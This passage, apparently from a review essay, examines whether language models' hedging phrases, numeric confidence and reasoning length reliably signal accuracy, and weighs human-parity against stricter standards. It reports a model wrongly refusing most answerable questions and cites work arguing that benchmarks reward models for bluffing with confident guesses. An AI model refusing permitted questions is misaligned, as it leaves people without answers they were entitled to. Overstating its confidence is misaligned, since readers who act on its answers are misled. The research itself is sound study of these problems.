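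Researchers first measured how often answers containing each phrase were correct on some questions, then used that rate to predict the accuracy of other answers containing the phrase. When the new questions came from the same set, the average calibration error was 8 points, about half the 17 points for confidence that the models stated as numbers. When they came from a different set, the error rose to 18 points. For GPT-4o, numbers were more reliable than phrases in both cases.

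This is probably because a phrase's accuracy mostly depended on how hard the questions were. It correlated with the model's overall accuracy on each set at 0.76 on average. The phrases' reliability ranking also changed from set to set, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21. Someone who learned how often GPT-4o Mini's "fairly certain" answers are right on school arithmetic could easily misjudge them on medical questions.

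A year later, Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked the same question about the model's own uncertainty instead of its accuracy. They estimated uncertainty by repeated sampling, as in the MetaFaith tests, and gave each phrase the average confidence of the sentences that contained it. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3, on 11 question sets and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

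The table covers five of the 13 models, and its last column excludes that category. The errors measure how far a phrase's average confidence was from the model's confidence in new sentences containing it. Ranking consistency is the correlation between the phrases' rankings on different question sets, where 1 means the same order every time.

| Model | Error on the same question set | Error on other question sets | Ranking consistency | Consistency without unhedged sentences |
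|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 4B | 10 points | 20 points | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 12 points | 21 points | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 points | 29 points | 0.46 | 0.18 |

GPT-5's errors were 11 and 26 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 8 and 12 points, probably in part because its phrases all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. That makes a phrase's value easy to predict but not very useful.

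The last two columns show that most of the consistency comes from whether a model hedges at all. If a model that has been told to hedge does so, the reader has some reason to think it is less sure than usual. The choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information for most of these models. Qwen3 1.7B is an exception, though it is one of the smallest.

Liu and Cohan also repeated the test on four models with a MetaFaith-style prompt. The prompt reduced the differences between phrases in the confidence they stood for, and for Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell by more than half. This supports the suspicion that such prompts work partly by making models hedge more evenly.

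### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

All these methods give each phrase a single value, but people use "likely" for a range of probabilities and disagree about the range. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024, for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference) represents each phrase as a curve that shows how much weight it gives to every probability from 0 to 100 percent. The paper applies this method to radiologists and language models.

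An analyst could represent "maybe", for example, as a symmetrical distribution that peaks at 50 percent. If the analyst divides the probability scale into five equal bands, each "maybe" claim counts as about 0.1 of a claim in the lowest band, 0.25 in the second, 0.3 in the third, 0.25 in the fourth and 0.1 in the highest. The analyst adds up these fractions over all claims, finds the share that were true in each band, and calculates the expected calibration error as usual.

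Suppose a speaker says "maybe" about every claim and exactly half of them are true. Most people would call her well calibrated, but with narrow bands the method gives her an error of about 19 points, because it treats the vague word as if she had been 20 percent sure of some claims and 80 percent sure of others.

For the radiologists, the researchers collected 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, each with a chest X-ray and a CT scan of the same patient. They treated the CT report as the correct answer because CT scans are more detailed. The curves came from a survey of how radiologists understand phrases such as "may represent" and "likely". Conditions that radiologists called unlikely were present more often than their words implied, and conditions they called likely were present less often. Radiologists tended to be underconfident about common findings, such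 as a partly collapsed lung, and overconfident about ambiguous ones, such as infection. Their wording also varied, with one preferring "may" and another "likely". The patients may not be typical, since doctors often order a CT scan because the X-ray left them in doubt.

The researchers tested the models on science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. The table shows the expected calibration error when the models gave their confidence as a number and when they chose from 12 phrases. To compare the two, the researchers replaced each phrase with the average of its curve.

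| Model | Science, number | Science, phrase | Misconceptions, number | Misconceptions, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 points | 7 points | 52 points | 22 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 points | 6 points | 42 points | 25 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22 points | 17 points | 50 points | 28 points |

Phrases did better in every case, but GPT-4o had supplied both the phrases and their curves. Calibration was worse when the researchers took the meanings from a survey of ordinary people. Readers will use the ordinary meanings, so the table overstates how trustworthy the phrases would be in practice.

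The method can also produce suggested changes of wording, such as replacing 30 percent of a speaker's uses of "likely" with "maybe". One suggestion was that radiologists write "may" instead of "present" or "likely" in some reports of fluid in the lungs. The method reduced the models' phrase errors on the misconception questions to between 4 and 10 points. The results don't show whether the doctors or the chatbots are better calibrated, because the tasks and the meanings of the phrases were different.

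### Reasoning length as a response time

The length of a model's reasoning trace is its closest equivalent to a person's pause before answering. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared human response times with trace lengths on the same problems for DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air and two sizes of gpt-oss. In a set of visual puzzles, those that took people longer also tended to get longer traces, but the correlations were weak, at 0.16 to 0.30.

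Length was much more strongly related to errors in the models than in people. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer took longer than a randomly chosen right one, calculated from Wang's results by assuming that the logarithms of the durations follow bell curves. A chance of 50 percent means no relation.

| Task | Reasoning models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 85–99% | 47% |
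| Inferences from short stories | 66–84% | 52% |
| Comparing relations | 72–92% | 41% |

The first row covers the four models with the most data, and the models in the last row made only five to eight errors each. Even so, in most cases trace length tracked accuracy at least as well as the delay before speaking did for the students who translated Lithuanian words, for whom the equivalent figure was a little over 70 percent.

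The time people spent on these tasks was a poor guide to their accuracy because people often give up. A quick answer can mean that a person knew the solution or that she stopped trying. Among failed attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than their failed ones. For the models, which rarely seem to stop early, failed traces were instead about 26 percent longer than successful ones.

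Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the last comparison is between different models. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares repeated attempts by the same model. Two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 each answered 150 mathematics problems ten times. On problems where a model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, its wrong answers were on average more than 5,500 tokens longer than its right ones. Problem difficulty can't explain this gap, because the right and wrong answers were to the same problems.

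How well a long reasoning trace predicts a wrong answer depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts answers to 500 mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93 percent right in its best group, which was shorter than average, and 44 percent right in the longest. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its output, the figures were 91 and 24 percent. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell by only about 27 points, and its longest group wasn't its worst. QwQ writes long traces even for problems it solves, so a user would need to know a model's usual length before treating a long trace as a warning, just as a listener would need to know how often a speaker usually says "um".

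How well output length separates right from wrong answers also depends on the type of question. Across eight versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, Althoubi found a discrimination score as high as 96.5 percent on one question set. On multiple-choice questions, he reproduced earlier results of 62 to 79 percent for reasoning models and 56 to 60 percent for others. The signal doesn't seem to require reasoning training, because the strongest result came from a Gemma 3 model without any. Wang found that DeepSeek-V3, which writes no separate reasoning trace, also gave longer replies when it was wrong about relations.

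Elsewhere the link between reasoning length and accuracy is weak or reversed. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tests whether models can find the causes and effects described in a document. Trace length was significantly correlated with performance only for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, and the correlations were below 0.2. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on its shortest quarter of traces and 0.58 on its longest quarter. Listing every cause in a long document takes space, so a short trace may mean the model missed some.

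Averages can also hide a link between reasoning length and accuracy. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) compares branches of mathematics and finds no clear link between average trace length and accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Doubao 1.5. This is compatible with the other results, because one branch may need longer proofs than another.

### "Wait" and "maybe"

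Reasoning traces often contain phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me reconsider", which resemble the hesitations of someone thinking aloud. Wang counted these phrases in the visual-puzzle traces and compared right and wrong answers of the same length, allowing for differences between models and puzzles. Wrong traces had 0.43 more of them per 1,000 characters, or roughly one more every 400 words. That difference is clear over thousands of words but easy to miss in a paragraph. In the task about relations, repetition distinguished wrong traces instead.

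*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) similarly finds that when models sorted classroom talk into categories, "might", "could" and "possibly" were more common in incorrect reasoning. So were "I think" and "I realize". Yılmaz and colleagues found no such link when people thought aloud while answering quiz questions.

"Wait" is a weak signal partly because models use it in more than one way. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes a "wait" that comes before the model has settled on an answer from one that comes afterwards. The first may lead to a new approach, while in the second the model is only checking or restating its result. Readers can't easily tell the two apart, because "Wait, let me double-check" can follow an answer that is already settled.

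*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compares how often sentences open with words like "wait" and "but" before and after the point where the model's answer is settled. In Gemma 4 26B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 14B, these two words were among the most common openers both before and after that point, and no word shifted consistently in all three models. Much of the visible reconsidering therefore happens after the answer is settled.

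### Hesitation that difficulty doesn't cause

A person's pause is informative because hard questions take longer to answer. A designer can make a voice assistant pause or say "um" regardless of how hard the question is. Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and its software inserts "um" before a random 30 percent of its replies. On average, "um" will precede 24 right answers and 6 wrong ones, so 80 percent of the answers after an "um" are right, the same as overall. Now suppose the software inserts "um" only when the model gives different answers to the same question on repeated tries, and that this happens for 10 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Then 42 percent of the answers after an "um" are right, compared with 92 percent of the others.

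The "um" sounds the same in both cases, and a listener used to human speakers will probably hear doubt in both. The second "um" is useful because something related to error triggers it. This is true even though software produces the sound and the model feels no hesitation.

Liu, Yona and colleagues tried several prompts, including one that let models use filler words to signal uncertainty. Compared with a plain request to express uncertainty, it raised the faithfulness scores of five models by 0.02 to 0.08. The gain was largest for GPT-4o Mini, but other prompts without filler words did about as well. This suggests that a typed "um" can carry a little information if the model uses it when it is unsure, though the score has the weakness described above.

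Displayed thinking time is a better guide to accuracy than a scripted "um" but a worse one than a human pause. A message such as "Thought for 40 seconds" partly reflects the length of the reasoning trace, and longer traces often predict error. But the time also depends on how busy the servers are, how fast the hardware is and how much reasoning the company or the user has allowed. If a company halves the limit on reasoning, answers will arrive sooner without becoming more reliable. If it adds a delay to make the model look thoughtful, that delay will be as unrelated to accuracy as a scripted "um".

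*U-Space* (2026) tests whether estimates of a model's uncertainty depend on trace length by lengthening a trace without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Some estimates still changed, rising or falling depending on how they combined the steps of the trace. Wang proposes randomly assigning different reasoning limits to the same model and problem and measuring how accuracy changes. This would show whether additional reasoning helps, and so whether a long trace is a sign that the model is struggling or the reason it solved a hard problem.

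## Arguments for matching people and for a stricter standard

A model's wording and the length of its reasoning are unreliable guides to its accuracy. What people say is often an unreliable guide to theirs too, yet we still rely on one another. A developer who wants a model's "definitely" to be a useful sign of accuracy could aim to make it as reliable as a competent person's in the same role, or more reliable, because models differ from people in important ways. Some researchers ask whether the model's readers end up as confident as they should be, without comparing the model to people.

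### When a person may assert something

Philosophers have long argued about when a person may assert something, meaning state it flatly as true. In 1975 Paul Grice proposed that conversation works because speakers cooperate. Under his "maxim of quality," speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

In 1996 Timothy Williamson defended a more demanding rule, the knowledge norm, which says that you should assert only what you know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* supports this rule by pointing out that "How do you know?" is almost always a fair reply to a flat statement, even though the speaker never claimed to know. If she answers, "Well, I think so," listeners take her to have replaced her claim with a weaker one. Another argument uses a lottery with a million tickets. If a friend tells you that your ticket has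 lost before anyone has announced the result, he is almost certainly right, but he seems to be overstepping because he doesn't know it. On this view, even a very high probability doesn't entitle someone to a flat assertion.

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2007 for a weaker norm, under which speakers may assert a claim if it would be reasonable for them to believe it. One of her examples is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it correctly because she can see that the evidence supports it. The teacher doesn't know that evolution is true, because she doesn't believe it, but her lesson still seems proper.

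Williamson's knowledge norm and Lackey's norm treat honest mistakes differently. Suppose a speaker says "definitely" about 100 claims, always on good evidence, and 97 are true. Her three false claims break Williamson's norm, because nobody can know something false, though he could excuse her. She may not have broken Lackey's norm at all. Williamson's norm is therefore like a demand for accuracy, while Lackey's is closer to a demand for calibration, because it allows errors that the evidence made unavoidable.

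None of these norms sets the percentage of a speaker's confident claims that must be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, other philosophers think the standard varies with context, so that some situations require knowledge and others only something less demanding, such as justified belief. This fits ordinary life, where we expect more care from a pharmacist at work than from the same pharmacist guessing a football score.

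### Whether models assert anything

Norms of assertion may not apply to language models, because it isn't clear that models assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe something, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet the first requirement, but one trained further for correctness may.

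Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are more sceptical. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, they argue that words get their literal meaning partly from certain intentions that models can't plausibly have. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) finds serious considerations on both sides of whether chatbots make assertions, and settles on an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". Marsili suggests that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people's intuitions conflict.

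The dispute matters less for the choice of standard than it might seem. A thermometer doesn't assert anything, but we still want its readings to be right. The dispute does affect who is responsible for a model's answers. If a model can't break a norm of assertion, the company that offers its answers to the public may still be answerable for them. The dispute also means that someone who wants the same standard for models and people can't justify it just by saying that both are speakers and therefore bound by the same rule.

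### The case for parity

On the parity view, a model should be as well calibrated as a competent person in the same role. A model that gives tax advice would have to match a decent accountant, while one that answers pub-quiz questions could match a keen amateur. The main attraction is that readers already know how to interpret such people. They have learned that a pharmacist's "definitely" about a drug is more reliable than a neighbour's. If a model's "definitely" is as reliable as the pharmacist's, they can interpret it the same way.

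A stricter standard may also lead models to withhold useful answers. A developer who can't improve a model's knowledge can still make its answers more reliable by having it answer less often. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but wrongly refused 56.77 percent of the answerable questions.

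Nahar and colleagues studied how people react to such refusals by having 599 people each rate 18 replies to questions on subjects such as health and law. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies, some true and some deliberately false. Depending on the group, the system never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Participants didn't rate a system's answers as more accurate if it sometimes refused.

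An answer can satisfy people without helping them. Someone who is content with a false answer about a drug may be worse off than someone annoyed by a refusal. But if refusals drive people to a less careful system, the careful one doesn't protect them.

Few people explicitly defend parity with humans as a rule about confidence. A similar position appears in medicine. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) answer "Not necessarily". They would accept error rates equal to those of humans if the software keeps to reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments.

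The weak point of the parity view is its assumption that readers infer the same confidence from the same words, whether they come from a person or a model. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) describes seven experiments in which people watched human and AI agents make choices and judged how confident each agent seemed. An earlier version of the study, *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, reports that observers thought the AI was more confident than the human even when the two behaved identically. The difference was smaller for more subjective decisions, such as naming an emotion. If readers hear more confidence in a model than in a person who says the same thing, a model that copies the person's wording will mislead them.

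Models may also mean something different from people by words like "likely". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) finds that models put such phrases in much the same order as people do, but give them higher probabilities. The finding concerns how models interpret the phrases, and they may use them differently when they write. If they use them the same way, a model might write "unlikely" for something with a 30 percent chance, and a reader who takes the word to mean 15 percent would underestimate the risk.

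It is also unclear which competent person a model should match. Weather forecasters and trial lawyers are both competent, but the forecasters are far better calibrated. The doctors in Meyer's study stayed fairly confident on hard cases that they nearly always got wrong, and nobody would want a medical model to match that. Requiring the model to match a well-calibrated doctor instead gives up part of the parity view, because most doctors in that study would not meet that standard.

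### The case for a stricter standard

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) make the fullest argument for holding AI to a stricter standard than people. They distinguish an honest system, which states only what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids stating falsehoods. They prefer truthfulness, partly because it is hard to check what a system believes. A standard of honesty could also backfire. If training rewards a system both for making a false claim and for believing what it claims, the easiest way to get both rewards is to believe the falsehood.

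Since nobody can avoid every mistake, they propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognize as such. The acceptable risk of falsehood depends on the context and on how confident the statement sounds. A claim that is more than 50 percent likely to be true could still be negligent if its wording suggests much more certainty.

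Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this is a higher standard than people usually face, since laws against lying often require intent to deceive, proof of harm, or both. They give two reasons for the difference. The first is that the usual pressures on human speakers work poorly on AI. A system may have no intention that a court could examine, and it may not care about its social standing. Someone who uses a program to lie also doesn't need accomplices who might expose him.

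The second reason is that a high standard would have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people. AI systems may eventually make fewer mistakes than human experts, and developers might be able to build systems that can't lie even when their owners tell them to. Compliance is also easier to check, because a company can record everything a model writes, while recording everything a person says would require constant surveillance. A rule for AI also wouldn't restrict people's freedom of speech.

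Another argument, which doesn't depend on lying, is that text lacks the involuntary signs of doubt in speech. A person who half knows an answer tends to hesitate before giving it, but a model's text reads the same whether or not the model nearly gave a different answer. To leave a reader as well informed as a listener, the model has to put into words what a person conveys through both words and pauses.

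Supporters of matching people can answer each of these arguments. Text written by people has no pauses either, yet people have relied on encyclopedias for centuries. The signs people give in speech are also fairly weak, as the recordings of spoken answers show. And although a model has no reputation to lose, the company behind it does, so readers could punish overclaiming by switching to a competitor. Evans and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it may be unclear who deployed a system or whether a falsehood was deliberate. Readers must also notice the error first, and in Sah and colleagues' experiment, people with a confident adviser seldom paid to check.

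The most serious objection to a stricter standard, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is that it could make people trust AI more, so that the remaining errors do more damage. Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time and its users check 80 percent of its answers. Out of a million answers, 30,000 are wrong, and users rely on the 6,000 of those they don't check. If a new standard raises accuracy to 99 percent and users stop checking, only 10,000 answers are wrong, but users rely on all of them. Evans and colleagues recommend extra precautions where the stakes are high, and still expect the total harm to fall. Whether it falls depends on how much less people check, which nobody has measured.

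They also worry about who would decide what is false, since a body with that power could be used for censorship or could entrench today's mistakes. This objection is weaker against judging calibration, because an evaluator can use only questions with settled answers and count how often a model's confident answers were right.

Evans and colleagues include good calibration in a broader ideal of truthfulness, but they set that ideal aside as too vague to enforce. Their paper therefore supports a stricter standard for accuracy more directly than one for calibration. They point out that a system that says nothing would also meet their standard, so they want developers to aim for usefulness too.

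### A million confident answers

Suppose a model is right 97 percent of the time when it expresses certainty, about as often as the most confident witnesses in laboratory studies were right about a suspect. If it gives a million such answers, about 30,000 will be wrong. No human adviser could mislead so many people, which seems a strong reason to hold the model to a stricter standard.

But the total number of errors means little by itself. If 10,000 human advisers each give 100 answers they are certain of, and 97 percent of those answers are right, they also make 30,000 errors. A person who asks one question faces the same 3 percent risk of a wrong answer whether a model or a human adviser answers it.

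The difference is that a model can repeat one error to everybody who asks the same question. The table shows three ways a million answers could average 97 percent accuracy.

| Who gets the same answer | Average number of people misled | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, since each answer is right or wrong independently | 30,000 | about 170 |
| Groups of 1,000 people, on 1,000 different questions | 30,000 | about 5,400 |
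| All million people, on one question | 30,000 | about 170,600 |

In the first row, the number of people misled is almost certainly between 29,000 and 31,000. In the last row, it has a 3 percent chance of being a million and is otherwise zero. If each wrong answer does the same harm, the expected harm is the same in every row. Shared errors are worse only if harm grows faster than the number of people misled. For example, a town can cope if 3 percent of its households wrongly think the tap water is safe, but perhaps not if they all do.

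Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two independent advisers are each right 97 percent of the time, both will be wrong on 900 questions in a million. That number rises to 30,000 if the second adviser is the same model as the first and repeats its answers.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to find and correct. Suppose one person in 1,000 checks the answer. If the 30,000 errors are scattered, about 30 people discover one, and each discovery helps only the person who made it. If a million people have received the same wrong answer, about 1,000 discover it, and the company can correct it for everyone who asks later. This is an advantage only if people report errors and the company acts on the reports.

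Real cases fall between the rows of the table. A model can give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, although Althoubi found that reasoning makes its wrong answers more alike. People's errors aren't independent either. Most people give the same wrong answer to the question about New York and Rome, and a mistake in a textbook reaches every student who uses the book.

### What the scale argument supports

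A stricter standard could mean better calibration, greater accuracy or more abstention. The argument from scale doesn't support all three equally, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose 800,000 of the million "definitely" answers each have a 99 percent chance of being right, and the other 200,000 each have an 89 percent chance. Overall, the answers are right 97 percent of the time.

| What the developer changes | Wrong answers | Wrong answers labelled "definitely" | Right answers given |
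|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30,000 | 30,000 | 970,000 |
| The model says "probably" for the weaker 200,000 | 30,000 | 8,000 | 970,000 |
| The model declines to answer the weaker 200,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 792,000 |
| The model knows more and makes half as many errors | 15,000 | 15,000 | 985,000 |

Changing how a model words its confidence doesn't change how many errors it makes. It can warn readers where most of the errors are, but only if the model can tell its weaker answers from its stronger ones. A model that is right 97 percent of the time but can't tell them apart could be perfectly calibrated by saying "I'm 97 percent sure" with each of a million answers, and readers would be no better at spotting the 30,000 errors. So anyone who objects to the number of errors is asking for something other than better calibration.

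Abstention removes 22,000 errors but also 178,000 right answers, about eight for every error it prevents. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than eight times as much harm as a right answer does good, which may be true of drug doses but probably isn't of film recommendations. A larger audience usually increases the harm and the good in the same proportion, so it favours abstention only where harm grows faster than the audience, as with the town's water.

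The scale argument best supports demanding greater accuracy. Halving the errors of 10,000 advisers means training 10,000 people, but halving a model's errors is one project that benefits every user. The same reasoning applies to the model's wording, which a developer also has to improve only once. Evans and colleagues allow for this by letting the standard rise as AI improves. They would always keep it low enough for most uses to remain practical, except where falsehoods are so harmful that it is better not to use AI yet.

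### Whether people tolerate fewer errors from AI

If the public already expects more of machines than of people, it may not accept a standard that only requires models to match people, whatever its merits. After software for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays got its first patient wrong at a Copenhagen hospital, Lenskjold and colleagues asked radiology staff what error rate they would accept in this task, first from people and then from AI. The 44 staff analyzed accepted an average of 11.3 percent from people and 6.8 percent from AI.

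Earlier research had found error rates of 10 to 14 percent for people reading these X-rays and 13 percent for the same software. So the staff would accept about as many errors from people as people actually make, but wanted about half as many from software that performed equally well. Lenskjold et al. suggest that people earn their coworkers' forgiveness by being liked, which software can't do.

The survey was small, and everyone answered the questions in the same order. The researchers also left out one person who would have accepted an 80 percent error rate from AI and 30 percent from people. With that person included, the average accepted error rates would be about 11.7 percent for people and 8.4 percent for AI, narrowing the gap from 4.5 points to 3.3.

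Other medical studies also found support for a stricter standard. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64 percent of respondents said that AI for disease screening would have to do better than the average specialist, and 80 percent said so about AI that helps with diagnosis. In the Swedish interviews in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, women were much more accepting of mistakes by radiologists, because humans make mistakes, while most thought that technology in healthcare shouldn't make any. Two of the women made the argument about shared error, saying that a radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but that an AI's errors would be systematic and could be catastrophic.

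Results differ when people have to make trade-offs. *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* had patients with an eye disease rank combinations of features, including the error rate, whether a person or AI made the decision, and whether someone checked it. The error rate and the checking mattered most, and whether a person or AI decided mattered little. Patients also hardly cared whether the checker was human. The staff in Copenhagen could name an ideal number without giving anything up, while these patients had to make trade-offs. The double standard may therefore arise partly from asking people for their ideal.

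All these studies concern how often a decision is wrong, and none covers how often a *confident* answer may be wrong. A person could want AI to make fewer errors and still think that its "definitely" should mean the same thing as a doctor's.

### Judging a model by its readers' beliefs

Both parity and the stricter standard judge what the model writes. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead define a model's calibration by what its readers come to believe. In their definition, a reader takes in a model's text, later meets a related question, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model is calibrated for that reader if, for every probability p,

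share of answers that are right, among those the reader gives probability p = p

The argument for this standard is that people act on their beliefs. Suppose checking an answer costs a reader $20, and acting on a wrong one costs $400. She should check whenever the chance of an error is above 5 percent. If the text leaves her 97 percent sure and such answers are right only 90 percent of the time, she won't check, and she loses $40 on average to save $20. The loss is the same whether a word, a number or a long, fluent explanation made her too sure. The standard also avoids arguments about what "likely" means, because only the word's effect on the reader counts.

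Band and colleagues turned the definition into a training method and tried it on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from the model and had another model combine them into one that included how often each claim appeared. After training on these summaries, the model wrote sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". They then rewarded it for text that led a simulated reader to give a high probability to the right answer. People who read the resulting model's text were better calibrated than people who read text from versions trained only to get facts right, and accuracy was about as good or better.

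Its readers were also about as well calibrated as those of GPT-4, which was far more accurate. A developer could therefore meet the reader-based standard with an inaccurate model, as long as its readers are suitably doubtful. Band and colleagues guard against the extreme case by checking that the model's confidence varies. They also told readers to ignore what they already knew, which helps isolate the effect of the text, but people with a real question will combine the text with their own knowledge.

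Since readers disagree about what "likely" means, the same sentence can't lead all of them to calibrated beliefs. Band and colleagues accept this and define calibration relative to a particular reader, but a company's model writes for millions. The company could aim at an average reader, but cautious readers would then trust the model too little and credulous ones too much. Stating probabilities as numbers would reduce the problem, but few people would want to read the resulting text.

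Even accurate confidence scores may not lead to suitable decisions. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed non-experts a machine-learning model's predictions and looked at how closely their decisions followed them. Calibrating the scores wasn't enough, and decisions followed the predictions more closely after a further correction based on prospect theory. This is Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people misjudge risks, which says, among other things, that people treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. Participants' reported trust in the model didn't change with the method.

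This correction puts the reader-based standard in conflict with the others. Suppose people who see "96 percent" act as if the chance were 90 percent. To get them to act on a true chance of 90 percent, a model would have to display 96. The model would be calibrated in its effect on readers, but the number it displays would be overconfident by 6 points, and Evans and colleagues would presumably call that number a falsehood. The correction also works only while readers don't know about it. As with the Canadian analysts' corrected forecasts, anyone who learns that "96" means 90 will adjust a second time.

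Readers can't be relied on to correct for a model's overconfidence themselves. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 percent of people working with an overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. People with the overconfident AI misused its advice 41 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for people with a well-calibrated AI. The advice improved accuracy by 7 points in the overconfident group versus 12 in the well-calibrated group.

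*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments rose and fell with the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a very confident AI remained surer of themselves after they stopped working with it, and immediate feedback reduced the effect only partly. So even if a model gives readers an accurate sense of how likely its answers are to be right, it could still make them overconfident in the next decision they make without it.

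According to its title, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) finds that an AI whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy can make people better calibrated, and it treats this as an alignment problem for teaching people to make decisions. A teacher might accept a tool that misstates its confidence if students judge better afterwards, but a patient who asks the same tool about her medicine needs its confidence to be accurate when she asks.

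## Written standards and how to test them

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document that describes how their models should behave. Both documents cover honesty about uncertainty, but asking a model to be honest or calibrated doesn't specify how often it may be wrong when it says "definitely". Researchers have proposed ways to score confidence that could supply that rate.

### What developers ask of their models

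*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic also uses it to train Claude. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes its reasoning on honesty, which starts from the role of honesty in human ethics and then argues that Claude's position and influence differ from any person's in ways that make honesty "even more crucial in Claude's case". The blogger counts calibration as part of this honesty. Like Evans and colleagues, Anthropic therefore asks more of Claude than it would of a person, but the passage gives no accuracy figure for either.

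*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior. The February 2025 version has a rule called "Express uncertainty". The list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* makes this rule a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, which a model may set aside if the context suggests it. "Do not lie" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" rank one level higher. The name "Express uncertainty" mentions neither a human benchmark nor a percentage. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. It also calls the Model Spec a living document, so the ranking may have changed since 2025.

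### Stating the threshold in the question

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks grade answers this way. They argue that this rewards models for bluffing, and point out that some human exams discourage guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

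They propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the penalty at several thresholds and what a model with an 85 percent chance of being right can expect if it answers.

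| Stated threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.85 |
| 50% | 1 | +0.70 |
| 75% | 3 | +0.40 |
| 90% | 9 | −0.50 |
| 95% | 19 | −2.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

Earlier tests had also penalized wrong answers, but their instructions usually didn't mention the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold, because the penalty determines how cautious a model should be and whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a separate test of bluffing would have little influence if the main rankings still rewarded bluffing.

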